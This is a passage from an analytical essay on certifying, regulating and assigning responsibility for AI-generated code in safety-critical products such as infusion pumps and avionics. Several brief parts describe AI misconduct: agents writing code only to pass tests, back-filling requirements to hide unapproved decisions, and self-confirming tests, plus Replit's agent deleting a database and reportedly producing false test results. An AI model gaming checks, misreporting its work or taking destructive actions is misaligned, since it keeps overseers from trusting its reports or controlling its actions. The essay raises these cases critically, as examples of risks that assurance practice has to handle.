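Engineers trace each requirement to more detailed requirements, then to the code and the tests. They write the tests from the requirements, not from the code, and measure how much of the code those tests run. If the tests never run some of the code, a test or a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there.

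The measure for Level A is called modified condition/decision coverage. Take the three conditions that activated the original MCAS on the 737 MAX: manual flight, flaps up and a high sensor reading. They allow 2³ = 8 combinations, but the standard asks only for tests that show each condition changing the result by itself. Four are enough, one with all the conditions true and one with each of them false in turn. For n conditions joined in this way, the minimum is

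n + 1 tests instead of 2ⁿ,

so ten conditions take 11 tests instead of 1,024. The four MCAS tests would cover the rule completely without anyone asking whether one sensor was enough.

Coverage can expose code that nobody requested. If the pump maker followed the same procedure, tests written from the requirements would never run the line that raises the dose limit after 1,000 hours. The coverage report would list that line, and somebody would have to explain it. But if the code instead looked up the limit in a table indexed by hours of service, every test would run every line, and an engineer would have to notice the odd entry in the table.

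### Industry, cars and medical devices

Wei and colleagues name two counterparts to DO-178C, IEC 61508 and ISO 26262, and medical devices have a third, IEC 62304.

| Standard | Ranks | What sets the rank | Treatment of tools that write code |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 61508, industrial equipment | SIL 1 to 4 | How far the safety function must reduce the risk | Strictest tool class; needs evidence that the tool meets its specification, or measures to control its errors |
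| ISO 26262, cars | ASIL A to D | Severity, exposure and controllability | Depends on whether an error could reach the car and how likely someone is to detect it |
| IEC 62304, medical devices | Class A to C | The injury the software could contribute to | No qualification scheme of its own |

Under ISO 26262, engineers score severity from 1 to 3, exposure from 1 to 4 and controllability from 1 to 3. The standard's table is equivalent to adding the scores, so a total of 7 gives ASIL A and a total of 10 gives ASIL D. Cruise control that follows ten metres behind another car at motorway speed could kill someone (severity 3) in a situation drivers meet every day (exposure 4), and the driver would have too little time to react (controllability 3). The total of 10 gives ASIL D, unless a separate braking system reduces the risk.

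A painkiller pump's software would normally be in Class C, the highest medical class, because an overdose can kill. A hardware cut-off outside the software can lower the class, but this is reasonable only if the cut-off works when the software fails, as the Therac-20's did.

IEC 62304 also has a category called software of unknown provenance, which covers ready-made software and older software without adequate development records. Generated code doesn't fit this category well, although a manufacturer might want to put it there because an agent's reasons are often missing too. The agent wrote the code for this device, so the manufacturer can still produce the requirements, design and tests that the standard expects for new code.

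### When a tool needs qualification

DO-178C treats code generators and compilers as development tools because they can introduce errors into a product (*A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development*, 2025). A developer may use an unproven tool if somebody verifies its output as thoroughly as handwritten work. To skip or reduce that verification, the developer must qualify the tool by producing evidence that it is dependable enough for the job.

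EASA lists five tool qualification levels. A tool that writes Level A code needs TQL-1, the strictest, and one that writes Level D code needs TQL-4. A verification tool can miss an error but not introduce one, so it needs TQL-4 or TQL-5.

Qualification follows a companion standard, DO-330. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a tool that checks programs mathematically, lists what the tool's developers would need: a document stating what the tool does and the limits of its coverage, a plan for verifying it, a process for reporting anomalies, and controls to ensure that projects use the qualified version. Each release that changes the tool's capabilities may need to be qualified again.

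A language model has difficulty meeting nearly all of these requirements, since both its version and its output can change from one request to the next. A manufacturer could solve both problems by keeping one version on its own computers and always taking the most probable token, but the model would then repeat its mistakes exactly too. The manufacturer would also still lack a precise statement of what the model does with any request an engineer might type, which somebody would need in order to verify the model.

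Statistical testing is not an easy substitute for qualification. To show that fewer than one in 10,000 functions from a model contains an error, a manufacturer would need 30,000 functions without a single error, by the same 3/n rule as for medical software. All of them would have to come from one version of the model and from requests like those in the project. Someone would also have to verify all 30,000 by other means, which is the work qualification was supposed to make unnecessary. In *Safety-Critical Software Process Assurance using LLMs*, a presentation for a company that sells assurance software, Seres (2025) considers DO-330 qualification "currently not feasible for LLMs".

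The alternative is to leave the model unqualified and verify everything it writes. The manufacturer needs to generate the code only once, so it doesn't matter if another run would produce different code or if the supplier later retires the model. EASA (2026), in a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, likewise accepts that an AI-based tool may not need qualification if somebody fully and independently verifies its output.

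Full verification limits how much the model can save. If writing code takes a share w of a project's effort, and the model makes it k times faster, the project saves

w × (1 − 1/k).

If w is 15 percent and k is 10 (both invented figures), the saving is 13.5 percent. To save much more, the manufacturer has to automate the verification as well, and the qualification rule then applies to the tools that do it.

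Seres gives the example of a model that writes a test for a function converting a sensor reading into a temperature. The test gets its expected answer by calling the same function, so it passes whatever the function returns. A coverage tool would still count the function's lines as tested, and the certification records could look complete even though nobody had checked whether the temperatures were correct.

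### Whether the existing standards are enough

One position is that existing standards suffice because they apply to the product and its evidence, whoever wrote the code. On this view, a stop routine that meets its requirements is equally safe whether a model or an engineer wrote it. The FAA's AI roadmap similarly favours working within existing aviation safety requirements and treating AI as a tool.

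Certification under DO-178C depends at least as much on the development process as on the finished software. The standard's objectives cover planning, development, verification and change control. Nobody can test software long enough to show that it fails catastrophically no more than once in 10⁹ hours, so the standard relies on the expectation that a disciplined process leaves few dangerous faults. The industry formed that expectation mostly from experience with code that people wrote or that conventional generators produced by fixed rules. The certification records of older aircraft can't establish whether the same process leaves equally few faults in a language model's code.

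The opposite position is that the standards fail because they presume an author who understood the requirements and made honest mistakes. Ji (2026), in *AI as Consumer and Participant*, makes a related argument about system models, the structured descriptions that engineers use to design a product. Ji took an example from the specification of a modelling language, in which a vehicle must stop from 100 km/h within 10 metres on a poor road. That requires a deceleration of

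v² / 2d = 27.8² / 20 ≈ 38.6 m/s²,

or about 3.9 times gravity, more than tyres can provide. When Ji asked a Claude model for a brake requirement to support this one, it produced a requirement with the impossible figure and warned that no brake could meet it.

The warning is evidence that a model can question a requirement. Ji is concerned that the physics came from the model's training and not from the engineering record, which contained no reason for the 10 metres. A human reader could have asked the engineer. Another model, or the same one with a different prompt, might give a different answer, and the record contains no basis for choosing between them.

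DO-178C partly assumes that developers' mistakes are honest. It requires tests based on the requirements, but it doesn't require anyone to hide them from the code's author. That matters little if the author is an engineer who wouldn't write code just to pass a particular test, but an agent might. The standard also requires that requirements added during development go to the safety assessment, so a decision to keep a pump running after a sensor failure should reach people who can judge it. An agent told to complete the paperwork could instead write a detailed requirement from its finished code and link it to a vague higher-level one. The record would then have no gaps, even though nobody had decided that the pump should keep running.

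Still, the standards don't depend on trusting the author. Coverage analysis finds unexplained code whether or not the author discloses it, and an independent reviewer can reject a requirement copied from the code. The existing standards are a sound basis for generated code at the higher levels, provided that the tests and reviews don't come from the model that wrote the code. They also need acceptance tests that the agent can't see and a record of which documents a model produced. Seres asks for the same kind of record, and so does Ji for system models. The case for relying on the existing rules is weaker at Level D, where assessors see little of the code, but the consequences of a failure are also less severe.

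New standards may fill part of the gap. The scope of ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024), a technical report, already includes using AI to design and develop safety-related functions. The scope of a newer series, TS 22440, also includes using AI to verify them, according to BSI, Britain's standards body. The TS 22440 draft has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *Facilitated feedback and discussion and comparison of markets views* (2026), workshop slides from ELISA, a project on Linux in safety-critical systems.

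### What regulators have said

Most of what regulators have published on AI concerns models inside products. EASA's remark about verified output is one of the closest statements to a rule for generated code, but it covers AI-based tools in general. A slide in Waller's *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap* lists trustworthy AI tools as separate work from the agency's main rulemaking. That rulemaking began in November 2025 with a proposal on systems that assist people or work with them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments closed in March and that a second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June the agency also released a draft extending its guidance to advanced automation and further AI techniques, with comments open until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

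The FAA has no published position specifically on code written by a manufacturer's model, judging by its main AI documents. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *What it will take to certify AI for commercial aviation* describes the guidance that the FAA and EASA are developing as covering software that learns from data. The FAA's *N 1370.52 Generative AI Tools and Services* makes contractors responsible for content they generate, but it is an internal policy for the agency's own work. AVweb's *No Chat GPT In The FAA* reports that the agency denied using ChatGPT to write air traffic code after a government list wrongly included that use.

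In August 2026 the American medical regulator, the FDA, asked for public comment by 19 October on devices that contain generative AI. RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026) quotes the agency's concern that "the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large" for traditional testing. That concern doesn't apply to a pump whose generated code is frozen, since that code has the same inputs and outputs as handwritten code. The FDA appears to have issued no separate guidance on generated code of this kind, so the ordinary requirements for device software apply. Consultants offer advice, as in Innolitics' *How to Get Your AI-Generated, Vibe-Coded Medical Device FDA-Cleared* (2026), but it doesn't bind the agency.

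Cyber-security agencies have given more direct advice. *AI Coding Assistants*, a 2024 joint paper by the French and German agencies, advises organisations to analyse the risks before introducing such tools, have developers check generated code, and expand quality assurance as output grows.

Financial supervisors have written about AI in decisions such as lending, but they appear to have no rule specific to generated code. Their general rules still apply, so the SEC's rule on trading controls, under which it penalised Knight Capital, would also cover an order router written by a model.

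### The revised Product Liability Directive

Certification governs whether a product may be sold, and liability law governs who pays when it injures someone. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) explicitly treats software as a product and makes manufacturers liable for defects without proof that they were careless.

The directive covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states have until that date to pass laws implementing it. A pump sold in November 2026 stays under the older rules even if it injures someone in 2030. A directive binds states, not companies, so if a country passes its law late, a patient there can't enforce the new rules directly against a manufacturer. A court can only interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording allows.

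Suppose a European hospital buys one of the new pumps, and its model-written dose counter has the clock-hour error. A patient receives 20 units in two minutes, stops breathing and suffers brain damage.

#### Who the patient can sue

The patient would most obviously sue the pump's manufacturer. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the patient can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. A company that made a defective component is liable too, if the pump's manufacturer integrated the component or agreed to its integration. The patient may have a separate claim against the hospital under national law if its staff were careless.

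It is unclear whether the patient could also sue the company that supplied the coding model. The directive counts intangible items as components, so the patient could argue that the supplier produced part of the pump. The supplier could reply that it only provided a tool, as a lathe maker does, and didn't manufacture what its customer made with it. The directive's preamble also classifies "mere source code" as information and not a product, and source code is what a coding model delivers. The patient could argue instead that the coding tool was itself a defective product, but would then have to show that a defect in the tool led to the injury, despite everything the pump maker did in between. No court has settled these arguments under the new rules.

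A manufacturer can't avoid liability simply by blaming the model. Khachaturov (2026), in *Reliable Software and Security Engineering with Unreliable Tools*, describes a Canadian case in which Air Canada argued that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected that argument in 2024 and held the airline liable. The case concerned wrong information about fares, and a European court need not follow it, but the argument is even weaker under the directive because the manufacturer's liability doesn't depend on who made the mistake.

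#### What the patient must prove

The patient must prove that the pump was defective and that the defect caused damage. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The pump's delivery record shows that it exceeded its hourly limit. The patient doesn't need to show who wrote the counter or why.

Other cases would be harder to prove. If the pump kept delivering after a sensor failure, the manufacturer could argue that stopping would have been more dangerous. If the stop button hung because the memory was full, a restart might have erased the evidence. The directive therefore requires courts to presume certain facts unless the manufacturer disproves them. A court must presume a defect if the pump obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use, or if it violated a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. It must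 also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

The patient also benefits from the software being identical in every device. In a 2015 case about pacemakers and implantable defibrillators, the EU's highest court ruled that if devices of one series have a potential defect, a court may treat each of them as defective without proof that the particular device had failed. That ruling seems to fit a coding error shared by every pump of one version.

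#### What the manufacturer must disclose

Once the patient has presented enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it holds. Disclosure is limited to what is necessary and proportionate, and trade secrets are protected. For the pump, the evidence could include the requirements, test results, review comments and the agent's transcripts. The court can require the manufacturer to present this evidence in an understandable form, which is useful when a transcript runs to thousands of pages.

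A manufacturer that fails to disclose the evidence faces a presumption that the pump was defective. But the duty covers only evidence at the company's disposal, and the directive doesn't require anyone to keep a coding agent's transcripts. A company that deletes them to protect itself could weaken its defence, because they might be its best evidence that an engineer had considered the dose limit, and a judge may draw conclusions from their absence.

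#### Defences and the model supplier's contract

Certification alone is not a defence. The manufacturer escapes liability if the defect resulted from obeying a mandatory legal requirement, but no such requirement made the counter reset on the clock hour. The manufacturer can also argue, unless national law excludes this defence, that the defect was impossible to discover with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. This defence depends on what anyone could have known, not on what the company knew. Testing the pump with one dose on each side of the hour would have revealed the defect, so it makes no difference that nobody had read the code. The company also can't rely on the pump having been safe when it left the factory if a software update under its control later introduced the defect.

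The manufacturer can't exclude the patient's rights by contract, but business contracts often limit the manufacturer's own claim against the model's supplier. Khachaturov notes that licence terms offering software "as is" shield suppliers. The pump maker may therefore have to pay all the compensation, even if the model plainly caused the error. Khachaturov expects insurers to ask for proof of verification and records of human review before covering such code.

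The directive provides compensation for death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for purely financial losses such as those of shareholders in a firm like Knight Capital.

### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act applies to products with digital elements that can connect to other devices or networks. It covers industrial controllers but not medical devices, type-approved cars or certified aviation equipment, which have their own rules. The manufacturer of a valve controller, for example, must supply it without known exploitable vulnerabilities, keep a list of its software components, and fix vulnerabilities throughout a support period that is normally at least five years.

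These duties apply in full from 11 December 2027. The duty to report started earlier, on 11 September 2026, and covers products already on the market. A manufacturer must send an early warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability in its product.

The act neither exempts generated code nor adds duties for it, but some of its provisions address known weaknesses of coding agents. Manufacturers must exercise due diligence when they use third-party components, which should include checking that a package suggested by a model is genuine. It is less clear whether code written by the model itself counts as such a component, but this matters little because the manufacturer is responsible for the security of the whole product. A violation of the act could also help an injured person's claim under the liability directive, if the security requirement was meant to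 prevent that kind of harm.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties on high-risk AI systems. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring or credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026).

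The postponement changes nothing for most generated code, because the code isn't an AI system. The act defines an AI system as one that infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. A pump that compares a dose with a fixed limit doesn't do that. The preamble excludes systems based on rules "defined solely by natural persons", which doesn't literally describe rules that a model wrote. But code outside that exclusion still has to meet the definition, and an ordinary comparison isn't inference just because a model wrote it. A scanner that uses a neural network to detect tumours would be covered, whoever wrote the software around it.

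As the provider of a general-purpose model, the company that supplies the coding model must give documentation to companies that build the model into their AI systems. A pump maker that only uses the model to write ordinary code isn't building an AI system, so it has no right to that documentation under the act. For high-risk AI systems, the act requires risk management, testing, accuracy and human oversight. It doesn't prescribe mathematical proof, though Khachaturov suggests that formal verification is becoming a legal requirement for such systems.

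### The position in the United States

The United States has no federal law like the European directive. An injured patient sues under state law, usually claiming that the manufacturer was negligent or that the product was defective. American courts have disagreed about whether software on its own is a product. The question matters less for a pump, because the pump is a product and the code is part of it.

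A negligence claim depends on whether the company took reasonable care, so how it used the model matters. Khachaturov asks whether an engineer is negligent for failing to find a fault in code that a model wrote. The answer would probably depend on what a careful manufacturer would have checked, and standards such as IEC 62304 are likely evidence of that. A company that released a dose limit nobody had read would have difficulty arguing that it took reasonable care.

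In 2008 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA's full premarket approval prevents most state-law claims about a device's safety. Most infusion pumps reach the market through a less demanding procedure, in which the manufacturer shows that the device is substantially equivalent to an existing one. The court ruled in 1996 that this procedure generally does not prevent such claims. A patient injured by an error in a pump's generated code could therefore usually sue, but might have no claim if the same error occurred in a fully approved implant.

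## Responsibility for harm and the ethics of deployment

A court can settle who must compensate an injured patient without deciding who behaved badly or who should explain what happened. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that people often confuse responsibility with liability, and asking only who must pay leaves out much of what responsibility involves.

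### Causing, blame, explanation and compensation

In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish causing harm from being to blame for it. In their example, a scientist carrying a tube of poison stumbles because a fly gets in her eye, and several colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her. People would condemn her if she had dropped the tube on purpose, or if it had broken because she neglected her duty to check it for cracks.

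A person can also owe an explanation without being to blame. In *AI and Responsibility* (2024), Kiener discusses a lorry driver who did nothing wrong but kills a child through bad luck. It would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. In Kiener's view, anyone who causes a harm they had a duty to guard against owes the victims an answer, even if they took every precaution. The driver's answer may be short, perhaps only that he took care and it wasn't enough. David Shoemaker holds instead that the driver has nothing to answer for, because the accident doesn't reflect any judgement he made. Kiener claims to give a better account of what the driver ought to do next, but doesn't claim to have refuted Shoemaker's view.

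Compensation can come from someone who did none of these things, such as an insurer.

Suppose a model writes the infusion pump's clock-hour dose counter, an engineer at the pump maker approves it, a regulator clears the pump, and a patient suffers brain damage.

| | Helped cause the injury? | To blame? | Owes an explanation? | Owes compensation? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's developer | Yes | If it hid or carelessly ignored a known weakness | Yes, about what the model tends to get wrong | Unsettled |
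| Pump maker | Yes | If it skipped checks that a careful maker would do | Yes, the fullest one | Yes |
| Approving engineer | Yes, if a refusal would have stopped the release | Depends on time, knowledge and freedom to refuse | Yes, about what they checked | Normally the employer pays |
| Regulator | Yes, if a proper assessment would have kept the pump off the market | If it ignored evidence or its own procedures | Yes, to the public | Seldom |

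Kiener treats answerability as all or nothing, so four parties who helped to cause the injury each owe a full explanation. Someone who contributed more may still have a stronger duty to explain and be the right person to ask first. A second engineer who would have approved the counter but never saw it did not contribute to the injury, so they owe no answer for it.

### Nissenbaum's four barriers

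In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum described four barriers to accountability in computing, which she restated with Cooper, Laufer and other colleagues (2022). First, harms are hard to attribute because many people contribute to them ("many hands"). Second, developers dismiss errors as unavoidable ("bugs"). Third, people blame the computer as if it were a moral actor. Fourth, companies own software without being liable for what it does.

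Lauwaert and Oimann illustrate the problem of many hands with the ferry Herald of Free Enterprise, which capsized in 1987 with the loss of nearly 200 lives. A crewman was asleep and had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the ship was unstable to begin with. Several people were responsible, and it was difficult to establish who was responsible for what.

Generated code adds contributors whom nobody can identify, such as the programmers whose public code made a model likely to write clock-hour counters. In *Mind the Gap*, Goetze identifies the distance between a system's designers and its eventual effects as one reason responsibility is hard to assign, and a model's developer usually doesn't know that the pump exists. The pump company may also have fewer people working on the code. If one engineer with a set of agents replaces a team of ten, the company can name a single person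 to the patient's family, but that engineer probably understands less of the code than the ten did together.

Suppliers openly warn that models make mistakes, which makes it easier to blame harm on bugs. But the same warnings weaken that excuse for a pump maker, which can't claim that an error surprised it.

Generated code probably makes it easier to blame the computer, more than it raises any other barrier to accountability. Few people were tempted to blame a compiler, but Replit's agent generated a statement that it had "panicked", and saying "the AI deleted the database" leaves out whoever gave the agent permission to delete it. Lauwaert and Oimann consider it absurd to hold today's systems morally responsible, because praise and punishment can't affect them.

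Only one of the barriers, ownership without liability, is shrinking. Europe's new product rules are reducing it for pump makers, but it is not yet clear whether they do the same for suppliers of coding models.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

The four barriers make a responsible person hard to find or to hold to account. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, made the stronger claim that sometimes there is no such person. In one of his examples, a lift that learns from the traffic in its building leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The argument can be set out in five steps:

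1. It is just to hold people responsible for a result only if they had control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose differently.
2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has that control. The operator has it while the machine works as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the manual.
3. A learning machine changes its own rules while it operates, and it has to make errors in order to learn. Neither the manufacturer nor the operator can predict what it will do in a given case.
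4. People often can't supervise the machine either, because it is faster or better informed than they are, or because supervision would cost too much.
5. Nobody therefore has enough control to be justly responsible for some of what the machine does.

Matthias adds that society can't realistically do without such machines, so it must find a way to deal with the gap in morality and law.

The third step doesn't apply to frozen code, which follows the same rules on the ward as in the factory. Matthias holds the traditional programmer responsible because people can inspect an ordinary program, follow an explanation of it and correct it line by line. They can do the same with generated code. The closest parallel to a coding agent in his work is genetic programming, in which simulated evolution produces the program. He describes the result as "machine-generated code that gets between the programmer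 and his product" and says the programmer can't check it for errors.

An engineer can check a twenty-line stop routine, but not a million lines in the time most companies would allow. That seems to bring back the fourth step, where Matthias includes supervision that is impossible "for economic reasons". His example is a program that detects lung cancer in remote areas with no experienced pathologist. He says nobody would need the machine if an expert could check every result. A pump maker is rarely in that position. It decides how much code to generate and how many engineers to employ, so it can't claim that the resulting shortage of people to review the code is outside its control.

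A gap could still open if the code contained a fault that no careful reader and no reasonable test would have revealed.

### Responsibility for a chosen risk

Lauwaert and Oimann reject the first step, arguing that responsibility does not require control at the moment of harm. Suppose a driver who knows he has epilepsy has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. He could not control the car during the seizure, but most people would still hold him responsible, because he knew about the risk, weighed it and chose to drive. By the same reasoning, a company that knows models misread requirements, and releases a model's code anyway, is responsible for the injuries that follow.

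*The Start Button Problem* (2025) applies this to a commander who activates an autonomous weapon that kills the wrong person. The commander had a choice about activating it and could foresee that it might make errors. But pressing start is, by itself, a poor guide to who is responsible. The nurse who switches on the pump also activates it, but unlike the pump maker's managers, she had no say in how the manufacturer wrote the code and no means of judging it.

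Foreseeability can also make too many people responsible. Everyone knows that software may contain errors, and if knowing that were enough, every user of every program would be responsible for whatever it did. Lauwaert and Oimann instead require knowledge of the kinds of harm that can occur. They also hold that a responsible person is a candidate for blame but may not deserve any. They accept that nobody may be responsible for harm that nobody could have foreseen. Their reply identifies who has to justify the risk but doesn't establish whether the risk was justified.

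*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reports a related reply by the philosopher Sven Nyholm, that when an AI system appears to act alone, it is often acting together with a team of people. This description fits coding agents, since people still make most of the planning decisions in a typical session.

### More than one gap

*Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) argues that the debate has conflated several problems, and distinguishes four gaps. A culpability gap arises when nobody deserves blame, and a moral accountability gap when people can't explain their own decisions to each other. A public accountability gap arises when citizens can't get an explanation from a public body, for instance because a private contractor won't disclose how its system works. An active responsibility gap arises when the people who build or use a system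 don't recognise their duty to prevent harm, or lack the ability or motivation to act on it.

They also point out that systems that don't learn can produce such gaps, so their analysis fits frozen code better than Matthias's does. In the pump case, it may be easy to assign blame but impossible to explain the failure. If the dose counter was released without anyone reading its code, the company's managers are at fault. But if nobody kept the transcript, no one can tell the family why the count resets on the hour. The active gap arises earlier, when the engineer assumes that the tests will catch any mistake and the tester assumes that the engineer has read the code.

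Kiener sees an abundance of responsibility. On his account of answerability, the engineers, testers, regulators and users who contributed to an accident all owe an explanation, so the practical difficulty is dealing with so many answerable people. Kiener disagrees with Santoni de Sio and Mecacci less than it seems, because many people can owe an explanation even if none of them can give a good one.

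Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also raise the practical concern that people in a system have less incentive to prevent harm the more they can legitimately avoid blame for it.

### The engineer who approved the change

Companies can also be too quick to assign blame, and blame the wrong person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) examined the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France flight 447. Human operators got much of the blame for both, although automated systems contributed to the failures. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver. In Elish's account, a human operator with little control over an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the reputation of the system and its makers.

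Khachaturov extends this to software companies that can attribute a decision to a person rather than the AI because somebody clicked "approve". He calls that person a "liability sponge" for errors they were unlikely to catch. An article on AIhub, a website about AI research, adds that such people also continually correct the system's mistakes, and the AI gets the credit for the resulting reliability. At the pump company, every fault the engineer catches would make the coding agent's record look better, and so strengthen the case for giving the engineer less time.

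Elish's idea doesn't excuse every reviewer. If the engineer had an afternoon to read the dose counter and approved it unread, the engineer deserves the blame. If a manager allowed half an hour for a change that takes four hours to read, and refusing would have damaged the engineer's career, most of the blame for the overdose belongs to the manager. The engineer is still at fault for falsely stating that the code had been reviewed, because other people rely on that statement. But that is a smaller wrong, and an investigation that blames only the engineer will leave the half-hour limit in place.

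### Horizon and the presumption that computers work

The people a system harms may also get blamed for its errors. An example that predates coding agents is Horizon, the accounting system that Fujitsu supplied to British post offices from 1999. It sometimes showed a shortfall at a branch when no money was missing. The Post Office demanded the money from its subpostmasters, the mostly self-employed people who ran the branches, and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

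A High Court judgment of 2019 describes several of the faults. In one case, a branch in Dalmellington, Scotland, transferred £8,000 in cash to a smaller outlet. The screen seemed to be stuck, so the user kept pressing the key. The system recorded the transfer four times, so the books showed £32,000 where there was only £8,000, a shortfall of £24,000. The court also found that Fujitsu's staff could alter branch accounts without the subpostmaster knowing.

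Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its findings in July 2025. He estimated that about 1,000 people were convicted with the help of Horizon's data. He found that a number of Post Office employees, some of them senior, knew or should have known that the original version of Horizon could make errors, yet the Post Office "maintained the fiction that its data was always accurate". At least 13 people may have killed themselves as a result, although he could not establish the cause of every death.

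Until 2000, prosecutors in England and Wales who relied on a computer's records had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and since then courts have presumed that a computer was working unless there is evidence to the contrary. Subpostmasters prosecuted by the Post Office could challenge this presumption only with evidence of faults, which the Post Office and Fujitsu held. When the Court of Appeal quashed 39 of their convictions in 2021, it found that the Post Office had in effect reversed the burden of proof.

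The presumption also rests on a statistical mistake. Suppose a system gets the monthly accounts right in 99.9 percent of 10,000 branches. It then reports ten false shortfalls a month. If ten other branches have a dishonest employee, half of all the reported shortfalls are false. Even with a system this reliable, a shortfall alone leaves only an even chance of theft.

Despite the scandal, the presumption was still law in January 2025, when the Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on whether to change how criminal courts treat software-generated material. The consultation closed that April and did not itself change the rule.

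A nurse could be blamed for a software fault, as subpostmasters were for faults in Horizon. If the pump's log uses the same clock-hour count as its dose limit, the log will show no breach after an overdose, and suspicion will fall on whoever was at the bedside. To defend herself, the nurse would need the code, the test results and any similar reports from other hospitals. Fujitsu had engineers who knew about some of Horizon's faults, but a pump maker that never read its generated code might truthfully say it knew of none, and a court might take that as a sign that the pump was working.

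### Safer on average

Once responsibility is clear enough, the next question is when a company may use generated code at all. One argument is that it should do so as soon as the code is safer on average than code written by people, because fewer patients would be injured. This argument is strong because what matters to patients is whether the dose counter works, not who wrote it.

Averages can hide who bears the risk. Suppose nine in ten of the pump's patients are adults, and generated code cuts their risk of serious injury from 10 to 5 per million treatments. For children, the other tenth, the code raises the risk from 10 to 30. The average is then

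0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 30 = 7.5 per million,

a quarter lower than before, although every child is worse off. Meanwhile, the manufacturer keeps the savings in programming costs. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci criticise the simple argument from fewer deaths for this reason, since it neglects individual rights and fairness.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider a better version by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller. Bridges sometimes collapse when no one is to blame, and society accepts this if the builders took all reasonable precautions. On this view, a new technology is acceptable if it reduces the total risk, keeps the risk to each person as low as possible, and meets the strictest failure limit that is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that nobody has yet settled what reasonable precautions are for AI. That reply has less force for frozen code, because the standards for medical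 and aircraft software already contain a great deal of guidance on precautions. The pump in the example would fail Simpson and Müller's test because of the children.

The objection that people haven't consented to AI-generated code has more force for a hospital choosing a pump than for the patients treated with it. Patients don't know that a model wrote the pump's code, but they never agreed to the methods of its human programmers either, and someone who arrives unconscious can't agree to anything. Users of a power grid have no practical way to opt out. A hospital can choose between pumps and could use information about how each manufacturer checks its code, so a manufacturer that conceals this information takes away a choice the hospital could have made.

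Correlated failures are more serious than independent ones. Suppose 100 pump makers each have a 1 percent chance of releasing a dangerous fault in a given year. If the faults are independent, one maker a year is affected on average, and the chance that ten or more are affected in the same year is less than one in ten million. If all 100 rely on the same model and share its mistakes completely, the average is still one, but it comes from a 1 percent chance that all 100 are affected at once. Hospitals can replace one brand but not every brand, so the same average number of faulty pumps could lead to many more deaths.

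Shared faults also make a good record less informative. Ten years without a dangerous fault would be almost impossible if the makers failed independently (0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000). If they all shared one model's faults, it would happen

0.99¹⁰ ≈ 90 percent

of the time. An industry that depended on one model could therefore look safer than it was for many years.

The argument from averages also needs evidence that generated code is better on average, which is its weakest point today. In the fairest comparison so far, Patel and colleagues found that agents could build on human-written code more easily than on generated code. No study has compared injury rates. A manufacturer can still defend a particular routine that it has tested and proved, but that defence depends on those checks and not on the general record of generated code.

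### What delay costs

Waiting for better evidence can also kill people. If new pump software would prevent 20 deaths a year, delaying it two years for more studies would result in 40 preventable deaths. Nobody would investigate those deaths, because they would seem to result from the ordinary risks of treatment.

How much weight this carries depends on how likely the software is to help. Suppose it either prevents 20 deaths a year or causes 60, and the chance that it helps is p. Using it everywhere for a year would on average save

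20p − 60(1 − p) = 80p − 60 lives.

Immediate use would save lives on average only if p is above 75 percent. At 90 percent, it would save an average of 12 lives a year, while a trial in a tenth of hospitals would save only 1.2, so the cautious choice would lead to about 11 more deaths a year. At 70 percent, immediate use would cause an average of four additional deaths a year, and the trial less than one.

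People who argue that delay causes harm tend to assume that p is high, which the evidence has not yet established. They also tend to compare generated code with nothing, when the alternative is usually a handwritten version that arrives later or costs more. The argument doesn't apply if delay would only postpone a saving for the manufacturer. The argument is strongest where generated code repairs a known hazard in pumps already in use.

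A trial is often the best compromise, but it has to count hazards as well as deaths, including every time a pump unexpectedly approaches its limit. In a trial covering a tenth of hospitals, the good outcome would be two fewer deaths a year and the bad outcome six more, and either change could go unnoticed among patients who were already very ill.

### What a company should have in place

A company should therefore be able to tell which model wrote which code. For each change, it should keep the model's name and version, the request, the documents supplied, the transcript, any later human edits and the name of the person who approved it. Without this record, nobody can give an injured patient a proper explanation. The record also limits correlated failure, because if one manufacturer discovers that a model version tends to write clock-hour counters, others can search for code from that version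 before a patient is hurt.

Navneet and Chandra want logs to record what an AI system changed, why, and how the change met the relevant standards. Because Replit's agent reportedly produced false test results, they also recommend logs that nobody can alter, possibly held by a third party. The software around the agent should therefore log commands and results automatically. The agent's own summary, which is also generated text, can be stored with them.

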